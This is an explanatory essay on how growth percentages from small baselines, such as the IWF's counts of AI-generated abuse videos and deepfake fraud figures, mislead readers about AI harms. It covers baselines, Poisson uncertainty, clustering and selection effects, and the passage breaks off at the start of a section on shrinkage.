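# Growth rates from small baselines and the perception of AI harms

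## Who counts AI harms and how growth is stated

Artificial intelligence can do harm when people misuse it, as in fraud with a cloned voice, and when it fails, as when a driverless car hits a cyclist. No single authority counts these harms. Database editors, child-protection hotlines, security companies and journalists each count the harms they can see, and they often report the change since an earlier period as a percentage. When a technology is new, the earlier count may be tiny, so even a small increase can be an enormous percentage.

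The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, published one of the largest such figures. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports a 26,362% rise in photo-realistic AI videos of such abuse, from 13 found by its analysts in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The percentage is correct, but a rise from 1 video to 265 would give almost the same result, as would a rise from 10,000 to 2.6 million. The IWF published both counts, but someone who sees only the percentage can't tell these situations apart, and can't tell how hard the analysts searched in each year or how many videos nobody found. These limits apply to the percentage and don't make the videos any less vile.

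The problem is much older than AI. In *How to spot spin and inappropriate use of statistics*, a House of Commons Library guide, Bolton (2010) gave the example of a 200% rise in cases of a disease, which sounds dramatic but may mean one case last year and three this year. Bolton advised asking of any statistic what it is compared to, since when, and who says so.

### The terms, and where they trip people

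Suppose a bank detects 1,000 fraud attempts in one year and 2,000 in the next. Ten of the attempts in the first year and 40 in the second use deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate a real person. These numbers are enough to define every term needed here.

| Term | Meaning | Deepfake attempts at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The count or rate in the earlier period | 10 |
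| Absolute change | The later figure minus the earlier one, in the units counted | 30 more attempts |
| Multiple | The later figure divided by the earlier one | 4 |
| Relative change | The absolute change divided by the baseline | 300% |
| Share | The AI-related part of a larger total | 1%, then 2% |
| Percentage point | The unit for the difference between two percentages | The share rose by 1 point |

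A percentage increase is the multiple minus one, times 100, so "300% more" means four times as many, not three.

People often misread percentage increases. In *The Off by 100% Bias*, Fisher and Mormann (2022) ran six studies with 2,395 participants, and 11 supplementary studies, on claims such as a vacuum cleaner with "125% longer runtime". Many participants read "125% more" as "125% of", which is only a quarter more, so their answers were exactly 100 percentage points too low. They made this error less often when the researchers stressed the difference between the two phrasings. For the bank, the same error would turn a fourfold rise into a threefold one. It hardly matters for a figure like 26,362%, since 264 times and 265 times are practically the same.

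*Typical Ranges as Scale-Specific Benchmarks* reports that very large percentages also have an opposite effect. In its experiments, a large relative magnitude looked bigger as a percentage (such as 500%) than in an equivalent form without the percent sign. The proposed explanation is that most percentages people see lie between 0 and 100, so anything above that range seems unusually large. These results don't really conflict with Fisher and Mormann's, because a reader can calculate too small a number from "300% more" and still be more impressed than they would have been by "four times as many". Neither set of experiments was about AI harms, so we can only guess how strongly either effect influences readers of AI threat reports.

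People also confuse percentages with percentage points. *Percentages and percentage points*, from Britain's statistics agency, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), explains that 10% becomes 9% if it falls by one percentage point, but 9.9% if it falls by 1%. At the invented bank, the share of attempts with deepfakes went from 1% to 2%, which is a rise of one percentage point and also a rise of 100%. The *number* of deepfake attempts rose by 300%, because the total number of attempts doubled as well. A headline has room for only one of these three figures, and a writer can pick whichever suits the story without stating anything false.

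The length of the period matters too (Bolton's "since when"). In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, published in TIME, Booth (2026) reported that AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. Over two years, that growth multiplies the count by 2.25, an increase of 125% rather than 100%. Booth also wrote that reports of malicious use had risen 8-fold since 2022. That is an increase of 700% or, if the period ends in 2025, a doubling every year. The same growth can sound more dramatic as "up 700%" than as "doubling every year".

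### Four kinds of source

Incident databases collect events from public reports, mostly news. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Ten articles about one scam count as ten reports but one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) puts the archive at over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in 2024. The database added 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to figures in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automatic monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language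 models sort clusters of news articles into incidents (actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated matter. This monitor reached 435 entries in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database added in all of 2025. Both draw on news about the same world, so most of that gap must come from how they count. Both also miss many events, and miss some kinds more than others. The direction of a trend can also depend on whether it is stated as a count or a share. According to the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

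Hotlines work differently, because trained analysts examine the material. At the IWF, they check whether a report leads to child sexual abuse imagery and grade the imagery by severity under UK law. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports in 2025, AI-made or not. This kind of count is firmer than a count of news stories, but it covers only what is reported to the hotline or what its analysts find themselves. Other counts in the same field can show very different growth. The head of Stop It Now, a helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, told the IWF that the number of callers describing their own use of AI to view or create abuse images had doubled in a year. That doubling and a 265-fold rise in videos may well both be true, since they measure different things, but someone who saw only one figure would get a different impression of the problem from someone who saw only the other.

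Security and identity companies count attacks on their customers, most of which never reach the news. *The Battle Against AI-driven Identity Fraud*, from Signicat, a European firm that sells identity checks, used the company's own detection data to report that deepfakes made up 6.5% of fraud attempts, "up 2137%" over three years. It also reported that 42.5% of detected attempts use AI, but this figure is an average of estimates from a survey of fraud managers and covers more than deepfakes. Entrust, another identity company, put the growth in deepfake attempts between 2022 and 2023 at 3,000%. Its *Top Fraud Trends and Considerations For 2025* (2024) repeated that figure beside a more tangible one, an average of one attempt every five minutes, or roughly 105,000 a year. A year later, Entrust's *Deepfakes social engineering and injection attacks on the rise* (2025) reported a 58% increase in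 deepfaked selfies. These firms probably see more attempted fraud than anyone else, but they also sell the defence against it, which is a reason to look closely at the figures they choose, though not to assume those figures are wrong.

The press chooses how to present these numbers when it reports them. Quinn's *Deepfake Fraud Explodes 2,000% In Three Years* put a rounded version of Signicat's percentage in the headline, while the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* opened with the two counts from the IWF's announcement. Much depends on what the original publisher put first. Official British guidance, the Government Statistical Service's *Writing about statistics* (2019), warned statisticians that journalists and press offices often reuse main messages verbatim, and that the biggest change may not be the most important one. Incident databases are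 also built from news reports, so the press both supplies data for the counts and reports the results.

### From event to priority

Between a harm and a decision about it lies a chain: event, detection, record, count, comparison of two periods, headline, reader's judgement, priority.

In one kind of scam, a caller clones a director's voice and persuades a clerk to send money. The scam itself is the event. For it to be detected, the firm has to notice that the money went to a thief, and somebody has to work out that the voice was synthetic. The event becomes a recorded incident only if the firm then tells a bank, the police or a reporter, and whoever keeps a register enters the case. The probability that an event becomes a recorded incident is its reporting propensity. The keeper of the register also has to decide whether to count each call, each victim or a gang's whole campaign as one incident.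 Someone adds up the entries, someone picks two periods to compare, and a press officer writes a headline from the comparison. Readers then form a view of how bad the problem is, and those who run a bank or a ministry can move money and staff in response.

Signicat put its percentage in the title of a press release on 20 February 2025, which appears in Treasury Today's *Fraud attempts with deepfakes have increased by 2137%* (2025). About eight weeks later, on 17 April, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech on bank security, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (Barr, 2025). He spoke of a "twentyfold increase over the last three years" in deepfake attacks and cited the press release in a footnote. Twentyfold is fair rounding, as the multiple is about 22, but Barr applied the figure to deepfake attacks in general, when it covered only fraud attempts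 in one company's data. He called for stronger identity checks at banks, heavier penalties and more investment in enforcement. It would be unfair to attribute these recommendations to one percentage, because Barr also cited other evidence, including a survey in which over 10% of companies reported deepfake fraud attempts and the case of Arup, an engineering firm whose employee sent thieves $25 million after a video meeting with a fake finance chief.

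Trade journalists covered the speech, and the OECD's automatic monitor picked up the coverage. The OECD's *Fed Warns* (2025) labels an article about the speech an AI incident because the article mentions one in ten companies as targets of deepfake scams. A speech that quoted statistics about attacks thus became an entry in a database of harms and could be included in the next count.

The form of the number matters most in the last link, calibrated prioritisation, which means ranking risks by expected harm, with confidence that matches the evidence. Expected harm depends on how many events are likely and how bad each one tends to be, and a growth figure gives neither. At the invented bank, deepfake attempts grew by 300%, from 10 to 40, and all other attempts grew by 98%, from 990 to 1,960. Deepfakes therefore rank first by growth. Assuming next year's numbers are like this year's, they rank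 first by expected loss only if the average deepfake attempt costs the bank more than 49 times as much as the average attempt of another kind. That could be true, since Arup lost $25 million in one go, but the bank can't tell from the 300% figure.

People still set priorities by growth figures, partly because those are the figures available. A company can publish a growth rate without revealing how many customers it has or how many attacks it saw. A percentage also has no units, so people can list videos, scams and database entries together as if they were comparable. Growth does matter for a harm that is spreading, because this year's count may be a poor predictor of next year's.

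Everyone agrees that the counts of AI harms are incomplete. They can still give the correct growth rate, but only if the register catches the same share of events each year. If it catches one event in twenty, and events rise from 100 to 400, recorded incidents rise from 5 to 20. Both counts are far too low, but the fourfold growth is correct. If the register catches one event in ten by the later year, it shows 40 incidents, an eightfold rise when events only quadrupled. For AI harms, there is good reason to think the share has changed. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of the technology.

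## The arithmetic of growth from a small baseline

The IWF's January figure was a 26,362% increase in AI-generated videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. By 24 March, when the IWF published *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), the 2025 count was 3,443, and the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives the increase as 26,385%. The three additional videos raised the percentage by 23 points.

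The formula for relative change explains why:

g = (x₁ − x₀) / x₀

Here x₀ is the baseline, x₁ is the later count and g is the growth. For the videos, g = (3,443 − 13) / 13 = 263.85, or 26,385%.

One more video in 2025 would raise g by one thirteenth, or 7.7 percentage points. If the IWF had found 14 videos in 2024 instead of 13, g would have been 1,892 points lower, at 24,493%. One video in the baseline year therefore changes g about 250 times as much as one video in the later year.

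The table keeps the 2025 count at 3,443 and changes only the baseline. Every baseline except 13 is invented.

| Videos in 2024 | Added videos | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,442 | 344,200% |
| 10 | 3,433 | 34,330% |
| 13 (actual count) | 3,430 | 26,385% |
| 20 | 3,423 | 17,115% |
| 100 | 3,343 | 3,343% |
| 1,000 | 2,443 | 244% |

If the final count is the same, a baseline of 10 videos gives about twice the percentage growth of a baseline of 20, though the number of added videos differs by only ten. The analysts who have to deal with the videos face practically the same situation in both cases.

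The slope of g against the baseline is −x₁/x₀², so with ten times the baseline, one miscounted video shifts the growth rate by about a hundredth as much. If the IWF had found 130 videos in 2024, one more would have lowered the growth rate from 2,548% to 2,528%, a negligible change.

The analysts could easily have missed a few videos in 2024. They first encountered this kind of video early that year, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, so they were presumably still learning what to look for. The IWF also says that analysts often recognise realistic material as synthetic only because they already know the victim. Chance alone can also move a count of 13 by several videos.

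### Other counts from the same year

The same hotline published several other counts for 2025, with very different growth rates. In March the IWF announced that AI imagery, stills and videos together, had risen 14% to 8,029 items. It reported the 260-fold rise in videos a few lines away in the same announcement.

The announcement didn't give the 2024 total, but the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 for the two years together. Subtracting 8,029 leaves 7,007 for 2024. The rise is then 14.6%, so the IWF either rounded down or used a slightly different count for one of the years. Of the 7,007 items, 13 were videos and 6,994 were stills.

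| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | +3,430 | +26,385% |
| AI stills | 6,994 (derived) | 4,586 | −2,408 | −34% |
| All AI items | 7,007 (derived) | 8,029 | +1,022 | +15% |
| Reports with realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +298 | +154% |
| All confirmed reports | 291,730 | 312,030 | +20,300 | +7% |

So AI stills fell by about a third, provided the IWF counted both years in the same way. The fall would disappear only if the derived total for 2024 were too high by more than 2,400 items.

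Why they fell is less clear. The IWF notes that many open-source video models came out in 2025 and that people who make this material may have switched from stills to video, but it doesn't record such switching and bases the idea on what its analysts have seen. The hotline also counts only what people report or its analysts find, so the number made could have risen or fallen while the number found fell.

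Videos rose 26,385% and stills fell 34%, but the total rose only about 15% because each growth rate counts in proportion to its baseline, and videos were only 13 of the 7,007 items in 2024. The increase of 3,430 videos equals 49% of the 2024 total and the decrease of 2,408 stills equals 34% of it, so the total rose by the difference between them.

The two percentages, "up 26,385%" for videos and "down 34%" for stills, also make the changes look far more unequal than they were. A count can't fall by more than 100%, but it can rise by any percentage. In absolute numbers, the rise in videos was less than one and a half times as large as the fall in stills.

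The 15% figure also has a weakness, because it counts one video as equal to one still. A video can contain thousands of frames, and until recently a realistic one was much harder to make. If a video should count for more than a still, the 15% understates how much the problem grew. There's no obvious way to weight one against the other, so it seems better to report them separately, with both counts for each.

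AI videos made up 5.4% of the criminal videos that the IWF assessed in 2025 (3,443 of 63,682). For stills, the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a share of 1% (4,586 of 449,298). Reports with realistic AI imagery made up about 0.16% of all confirmed reports. The IWF calls the AI proportion "comparatively small". Still, about one criminal video in 18 was AI-made less than two years after the analysts first came across such a video, which is arguably more informative than the growth rate.

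### One multiple rests on a single video

UK law sorts this material into three categories, with A the most severe. The IWF reports that AI videos in Category A increased over 550-fold in 2025, those in Category B over 120-fold and those in Category C over 180-fold. It doesn't list the 2024 counts beside these multiples, but readers can work them out.

The IWF announced in January that about 2,230 of the 3,440 videos were in Category A and about 1,020 were in Category B, which leaves about 190 for Category C. Dividing each count by its multiple gives 4.1, 8.5 and 1.1. The IWF wrote "over" before each multiple, so the true baselines must be whole numbers slightly smaller than these results. This suggests baselines of 4, 8 and 1, which add up to 13.

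| Category | 2024 (implied) | 2025 (approximate) | Added videos | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2,230 | 2,226 | 558 |
| B | 8 | 1,020 | 1,012 | 128 |
| C | 1 | 190 | 189 | 190 |

The 180-fold increase in Category C is therefore a rise from one video in 2024 to about 190. If analysts had found a second such video in 2024, the multiple would have been about 95.

The table also shows that Category C grew faster than Category B, even though B gained more than five times as many videos. A single borderline judgement could reverse this ranking by growth. If an analyst had put one of the eight Category B videos from 2024 into Category C instead, the multiple for B would have risen to 146, the multiple for C would have fallen to 95, and B would have been the faster-growing category. The number of videos added in each category would have changed by only one.

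Rearranging the growth formula shows when such reversals can happen. The absolute change equals the growth multiplied by the baseline:

x₁ − x₀ = g × x₀

If two harms start from the same baseline, the one with the higher growth rate also adds more cases. But a harm with a smaller baseline can grow faster and still add fewer cases, and this happens easily when baselines are as unequal as those in AI misuse data.

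The contrast is starker in reports to the hotline. Confirmed reports with realistic AI imagery rose 154%, an increase of 298, while all other confirmed reports rose just under 7%, an increase of about 20,000. A manager who hired analysts in proportion to growth rates would have assigned nearly all of them to AI imagery, which accounted for about 1.5% of the added reports. As at the invented bank, only a large difference in severity or workload could justify that allocation.

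### Zero baselines

For a given increase, the growth rate rises without limit as the baseline shrinks towards zero, and at zero it is undefined. If the IWF found no AI videos in 2023, as its account of first encountering them in early 2024 implies, the count rose from 0 to 13 in 2024, and calculating the growth rate would mean dividing 13 by 0. Calling such a rise "infinite", as people sometimes do, doesn't indicate its size, because a rise from 0 to 1 would be infinite too.

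This leaves a gap in any ranking by growth. A harm that rises from one case to 190 grows by 18,900% and ranks near the top, while a harm that rises from no cases to 3,000 has no growth rate and may drop off the list, even though it's the bigger and more surprising change. If the analysts hadn't found that one Category C video in 2024, the IWF couldn't have published a multiple for the category.

Some analysts avoid the problem by adding a small constant to both counts before dividing. This always gives a number, but one that depends on the constant. For a rise from 0 to 13, adding 1 to each count gives a multiple of 14, and adding 0.5 gives 27. Neither multiple is more correct than the other. Writing "from 0 to 13" is shorter and involves no arbitrary choice.

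### The choice of window

The IWF's data could produce an even larger growth rate than the annual one. In a July 2025 press release, the IWF (2025) reported that analysts had found 1,286 AI videos in the first six months of that year, against two in the same months of 2024, a rise of 64,200%. The IWF's *Major increase in child sexual abuse videos made with AI* (2025) summarises a report by Channel 4 News, a British television programme, that used rounder numbers of 1,300 videos compared with two, "over 600 times more". Rounding 1,286 up to 1,300 is harmless, but with a baseline of two it adds 700 percentage points to the growth rate.

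According to the same press release, the number of webpages with AI imagery rose from 42 to 210, a 400% increase, for the same hotline and the same six months.

Subtracting the half-year counts from the annual ones gives 11 videos for the second half of 2024 and 2,157 for the second half of 2025, assuming the IWF didn't later revise the half-year counts. The four half-years can be compared in several ways, and all the rows below describe the same 3,456 videos.

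| Comparison | Earlier count | Later count | Added videos | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | 2 | 1,286 | 1,284 | 64,200% |
| Second half of 2024 to second half of 2025 | 11 | 2,157 | 2,146 | 19,509% |
| All of 2024 to all of 2025 | 13 | 3,443 | 3,430 | 26,385% |
| First half of 2025 to second half of 2025 | 1,286 | 2,157 | 871 | 68% |

From the first row to the second, the growth rate drops by more than two thirds while the number of added videos rises by two thirds. The rate fell because the baseline rose from two videos to 11. The analysts were finding more videos than ever in the second half of 2025, but anyone who followed only the percentages would have concluded that the problem was easing.

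The last row is the least dramatic but probably the most useful for someone who wants to know what was happening at the end of 2025. Both of its counts are large, so a few missed videos would hardly affect it. Statisticians often prefer to compare the same months of successive years because many things vary with the seasons, but for something that barely existed a year earlier, that means comparing with an almost empty period. Even from the larger baseline in the last row, a rise of 68% in six months is fast by any ordinary standard.

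### The 2026 counts

In autumn 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. The count, which covers only still images, rose 40%, from 4,512 to 6,310, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The Belgian broadcaster BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026) gives the same two numbers.

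It isn't clear why the 2025 count is 74 lower than the 4,586 on the IWF's page about that year's images. With 4,586 as the baseline, the rise would be 38% instead of 40%. Those 74 images change the growth rate by about two percentage points, whereas a single video in the 2024 baseline changes it by 1,892 points.

A bigger problem is that the 40% figure compares six months with twelve. The analysts found an average of 376 AI stills per month in 2025 and 1,052 per month in the first half of 2026, a rise of 180%. Comparing a half year with a full year therefore makes the growth look much smaller than it was. Passing last year's total by June is a useful milestone because it is easy to grasp, but "up 40%" describes the pace poorly.

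The same flaw affects the count from Report Remove, a service that helps children in Britain get sexual images of themselves blocked online. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), a news item based on data from the IWF and the helpline Childline. The monthly rate more than doubled, though the 2026 total is only 6% higher because it covers half a year. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software, so the count doesn't measure AI misuse alone.

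The size of a change is hard to judge from a percentage alone, as the figures for videos and stills show. Between 2024 and 2025, the analysts' monthly average of AI videos rose by 26,385%, or 286 more videos a month. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, their monthly average of AI stills rose by 180%, or 676 more stills a month. The increase in stills was larger in number despite the far smaller percentage, though a video and a still are not equivalent. It also more than reversed the previous year's fall in stills.

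The growth rate for videos will almost certainly fall sharply, even if the number of videos keeps rising. If the IWF found 10,000 AI videos in 2026, the rise would be 190%, and the increase of 6,557 videos would be nearly twice the increase in 2025. A journalist could correctly report that growth had dropped from 26,385% to 190%, even though the number of videos had risen by more than in any previous year. To match the 2025 growth rate, the analysts would have to find about 912,000 AI videos in 2026, which is 14 times the number of criminal videos, AI-made or not, that they assessed in 2025.

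### Why the IWF is alarmed

The IWF has good reasons for concern that don't depend on the 13 videos of 2024. The best evidence in its counts is about severity. Of the AI videos it found in 2025, 65% were in Category A, the most severe, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos. Both percentages come from the same year and from thousands of videos, so the comparison is much more reliable than any growth rate with a baseline of 13. At the 43% rate, about 1,480 of the AI videos would have been in Category A, but the analysts found 2,233. AI videos made up about 8% of all Category A videos, compared with 5.4% of videos overall.

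The share of AI videos in Category A, one measure of severity, seems to have doubled between the two years, from 31% to 65%. But the 2024 share is based on only 13 videos, four of them in Category A going by the implied baselines. Two additional Category A videos that year would have raised it to 40%.

AI stills are also more often in the gravest category than other criminal stills, though the gap is smaller. The IWF puts 23% of AI stills in Category A, against 15% of the others. AI stills are more often in the least grave category as well, at 64% against 50%, so they are not simply more severe.

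Other reasons concern the material's effect on people. The IWF stresses that much of it depicts real children, including known victims of past abuse, and that the harm to them can be deep and lasting. Counting items doesn't measure this harm well. As the IWF points out, one child may appear many times in its data, so the 8,029 items could depict far fewer children, some of whom may have suffered from hundreds of images each.

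The IWF also warned in January that criminals with minimal technical knowledge can now make such material at scale. This claim about what criminals can do could justify acting early even if few videos had been found so far.

The charity also argues that viewing this material can make people more likely to abuse children in person. Helen Rance of Britain's National Crime Agency similarly warns in the IWF's March announcement that AI material "fuels and escalates offending". The hotline's counts can't show whether this is true. The head of the Stop It Now helpline told the IWF that 91% of callers who admitted to viewing AI-made images had also viewed non-AI images of real children. This suggests a strong overlap among people who contact the helpline, but it doesn't show which kind of material they saw first or whether one led to the other.

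Even a perfect count of videos would miss some of the harm. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-made and that no real child was involved. Realistic AI videos make this claim easier to believe, so they could help someone escape conviction for abuse committed without AI.

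## Chance and selection in small counts

The IWF's analysts found 13 AI videos in 2024, but with slightly different luck they might have found 9 or 18. This is true even though 13 is a complete count, not an estimate from a sample. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues explain in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* that the US National Center for Health Statistics treats a year's deaths as one of many results that could have arisen under the same circumstances. Similarly, 13 is exactly what the analysts found, but only a rough guide to the underlying rate at which such videos were turning up. Anyone who wants to know where the problem is heading needs that rate.

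The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. It describes events that happen independently of each other at a constant average rate, and it needs only one number, the expected count λ. The probability of counting exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Suppose one kind of incident has an expected count of 2 a year. The chance of having no incidents in a given year is 14%. The chance is 27% each for one and two incidents, 18% for three, and 14% for four or more. One incident this year and four the next would be unremarkable, even if the underlying rate hadn't changed.

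The typical size of these chance movements (the standard deviation) is √λ, which grows more slowly than the count. It is half of an expected count of 4, 28% of 13, 10% of 100 and less than 2% of 3,443. Kochanek and colleagues advise considerable caution with counts of fewer than about 100 deaths.

### An interval for the multiple

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database has 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 on chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, a sixfold rise. We can use an exact method from *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) to find out how much of this rise could be due to chance.

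The trick is to take the total of 14 entries as given and ask how they split between the two years. If the underlying rate stayed the same, each entry was equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a fair coin. Twelve or more heads in 14 tosses come up only 0.65% of the time, so "no change" is a poor explanation. If the later rate was θ times the earlier one, the coin is biased, and each entry falls in the later year with probability

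p = θ / (1 + θ)

The 95% interval contains every θ for which 12 out of 14 would not be surprisingly high or low. At the lower end, θ = 1.34, the chance of 12 or more is 2.5%. At the upper end, θ = 55, the chance of 12 or fewer is 2.5%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a rise of about a third to a 55-fold rise. "Up 500%" correctly describes the change from 2 to 12, but 14 entries are far too few to estimate the underlying increase that precisely.

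For the IWF's rise from 13 videos to 3,443, a multiple of 265, the same method gives an interval from about 155 to 500. Chance can't explain a rise that large, even at the low end. But the multiple is much less precise than it looks, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the baseline. The expected count for 2024 could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 22, while the count for 2025 is uncertain by only about 3% either way. For the mildest category, which rose from one video to about 190, the interval is roughly 34 to 7,500.

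The table uses Fay's method to show how large a rise between two periods of equal length must be before chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

| Earlier count | Smallest later count whose 95% interval excludes "no change" | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | undefined |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 27 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 131 | 1.3 |

A fourfold rise from 2 to 8 is weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed, while a one-third rise from 100 is fairly good evidence. The exact cut-offs depend a little on the test. *exactci* (Fay, 2026) compares 2 events in one group with 10 in another that had slightly more time at risk. One common test finds the difference significant at the 5% level (p = 0.042) and another doesn't (p = 0.061). With counts this small, I'd be wary of any conclusion that depends on which of two respectable tests is used.

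### Incidents come in clusters

All these intervals assume that incidents are independent, which AI incidents often aren't. A gang that clones one director's voice will probably try it on several firms. One lawsuit over a chatbot can prompt others, and each can generate its own news coverage.

Suppose a database records 6 scams in one year and 36 in the next. If the scams are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the sixfold rise runs from 2.5 to 17. But if each gang ran three of the scams, the database holds only 2 independent events in the first year and 12 in the second, and the interval widens to 1.3 to 55. Additional scams by the same gang add little information about the trend.

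This problem was severe when Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's automatic monitor for the same chatbot harms. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about how chatbots tend to behave, they had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. If we treated the 77 entries as independent, we would estimate an increase of between about 5-fold and 23-fold. With one case and then three, the change could be anything from a fall of three quarters to a rise of more than 150-fold, so we can infer almost nothing about the trend from these cases.

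Drug-safety databases have the same problem. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, examined VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. It held 886 reports linking the cancer drug docetaxel with anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, when about 101 were expected. But 95% of the 886 listed the same seven complaints, a combination that appeared only six other times among the database's nearly 40 million reports. This cluster probably came from a single court case. Without it, there were 67 reports, fewer than the 97 expected.

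Data breaches offer a more direct test of the Poisson model. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analysed a public list of American breaches from 2005 to 2015. The daily counts varied far more than a Poisson distribution allows. A negative binomial distribution, in which the variance can exceed the mean, fitted them well. This could happen if breach rates differ across attackers and organisations, or if companies bunch their announcements before weekends and holidays.

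Edwards and colleagues found no upward trend in either the number or the size of breaches on their list, although security companies were publishing alarming growth figures during that decade, including a fivefold rise in exposed identities in a single year. A few very large breaches can make one year look much worse than the last. The list covers only breaches that became public, and it ended in 2015, so it's no guide to the present level of attacks. But it shows that a series can produce dramatic annual increases for years without an upward trend.

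### The fastest riser among twenty

So far each rise has stood alone. In practice, someone who publishes a growth figure has usually looked at several series and picked one.

A hypothetical monitor follows 20 categories of AI misuse that vary independently, each with a constant expected count of 2 a year. For any one category, the chance of counting 0 or 1 in the first year is 40.6%, and the chance of counting 4 or more in the second is 14.3%. The product, 5.8%, is the chance of a jump from 0 or 1 to at least 4. The chance that none of the 20 categories makes such a jump is 0.942²⁰, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one does is about 70%.

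A rise from 1 to 4 is an increase of 300%, which is large enough for a headline. The monitor has a 99% chance of finding at least one category that has at least doubled from a count above zero. Someone who reports the fastest-growing category will therefore nearly always have an increase to report, even if the underlying rates haven't changed and nobody is being dishonest. A writer who can also choose among countries, AI tools and starting dates has even more comparisons to pick from.

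The effect depends on the counts being small. If the expected count in each category were 200 instead of 2, a count would almost never double by chance. Selection also has little effect on the IWF's figure for videos, because videos would still have been by far the fastest-growing of its published series if the analysts had found 22 in 2024. Selection matters more for the multiples by severity, because their baselines were even smaller.

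The imaginary monitor's risers, the categories that reached 4 or more, had an average count of 4.5. Their expected count in the following year is still 2, so on average they fall by 56%. This is regression to the mean. A result chosen for being extreme will usually be followed by a more ordinary one, because the extreme result was partly luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat.

Regression to the mean makes countermeasures look better than they are. A bank that buys a voice-clone detector after its worst year will probably see fewer voice-clone scams the next year even if the detector doesn't work, unless the underlying problem is growing fast enough to hide the effect. The UK Statistics Authority's *Statistical guidance on crime and policing statistics* (2013), written for the press officers of elected police commissioners, gives an invented example in which knife homicides fall 27% in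 areas with a new scheme and rise 13% elsewhere. It recommends saying that the figures "suggest" the scheme had an effect, not that they prove it did. The comparison with other areas helps, but only if the commissioner didn't pick the trial areas because they had just had a bad year.

### Rates that statisticians withhold

The simplest remedy is to leave the percentage out. The same British guidance advises caution with percentages when numbers are small, for instance below 100, and recommends giving the counts instead, such as one homicide compared with two the previous year rather than a 50% fall. Any percentage that is used should come with the counts, as in the guidance's example of a 42% fall in homicides, from 19 to 11. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, chance would split 30 homicides between the two periods at least that unevenly about one time in five.

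The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has a stricter rule. For data from 1989 to 2022, it printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, a limit that Kochanek and colleagues call convenient "if somewhat arbitrary". For data from 2023 onwards, the agency follows a standard it published in March 2023 (National Center for Health Statistics, 2023). It withholds a rate if there are fewer than 10 deaths, or if the 95% interval is wider than 160% of the rate.

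These rules concern death rates, not growth in AI harms, but they can be applied to the IWF's baselines. The older rule would have replaced a rate based on the full-year baseline of 13 with an asterisk. The newer rule would allow it, because the interval from about 7 to 22 is only 118% as wide as the count. The baseline of two videos for the first half of 2024, used for the 64,200% figure, fails both rules. Two careful organizations could therefore disagree about whether to publish a growth rate for the full year, but neither would have a reason to withhold the count of 13.

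Requiring a minimum baseline count delays the reporting of growth rates for new harms. Suppose a harm really doubles every year, starting from one case. If statisticians withhold growth rates until the baseline reaches 10, the first one appears in the sixth year, when the count is 32. With a minimum of 20, it appears in the seventh, when the count is 64.

Testing each rise with an interval instead of setting a fixed minimum can still miss real rises in small counts. For the monitor with 20 unchanging categories, announcing only rises whose 95% interval excludes "no change" would cut the chance of a false alarm from 70% to about 5%. But if the expected count in one category tripled from 2 to 6, the monitor would have only a 17% chance of announcing the rise that year. It would almost always announce a tripling from 20 to 60.

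### Shrinkage

Drug-safety analysts can't wait for large counts, because a dangerous side effect may first show up in a handful of reports. They screen databases of reports for drug-reaction pairs that occur more often than expected. The expected count E is the number of reports on the drug times the number on the reaction, divided by the total number of reports in the database.

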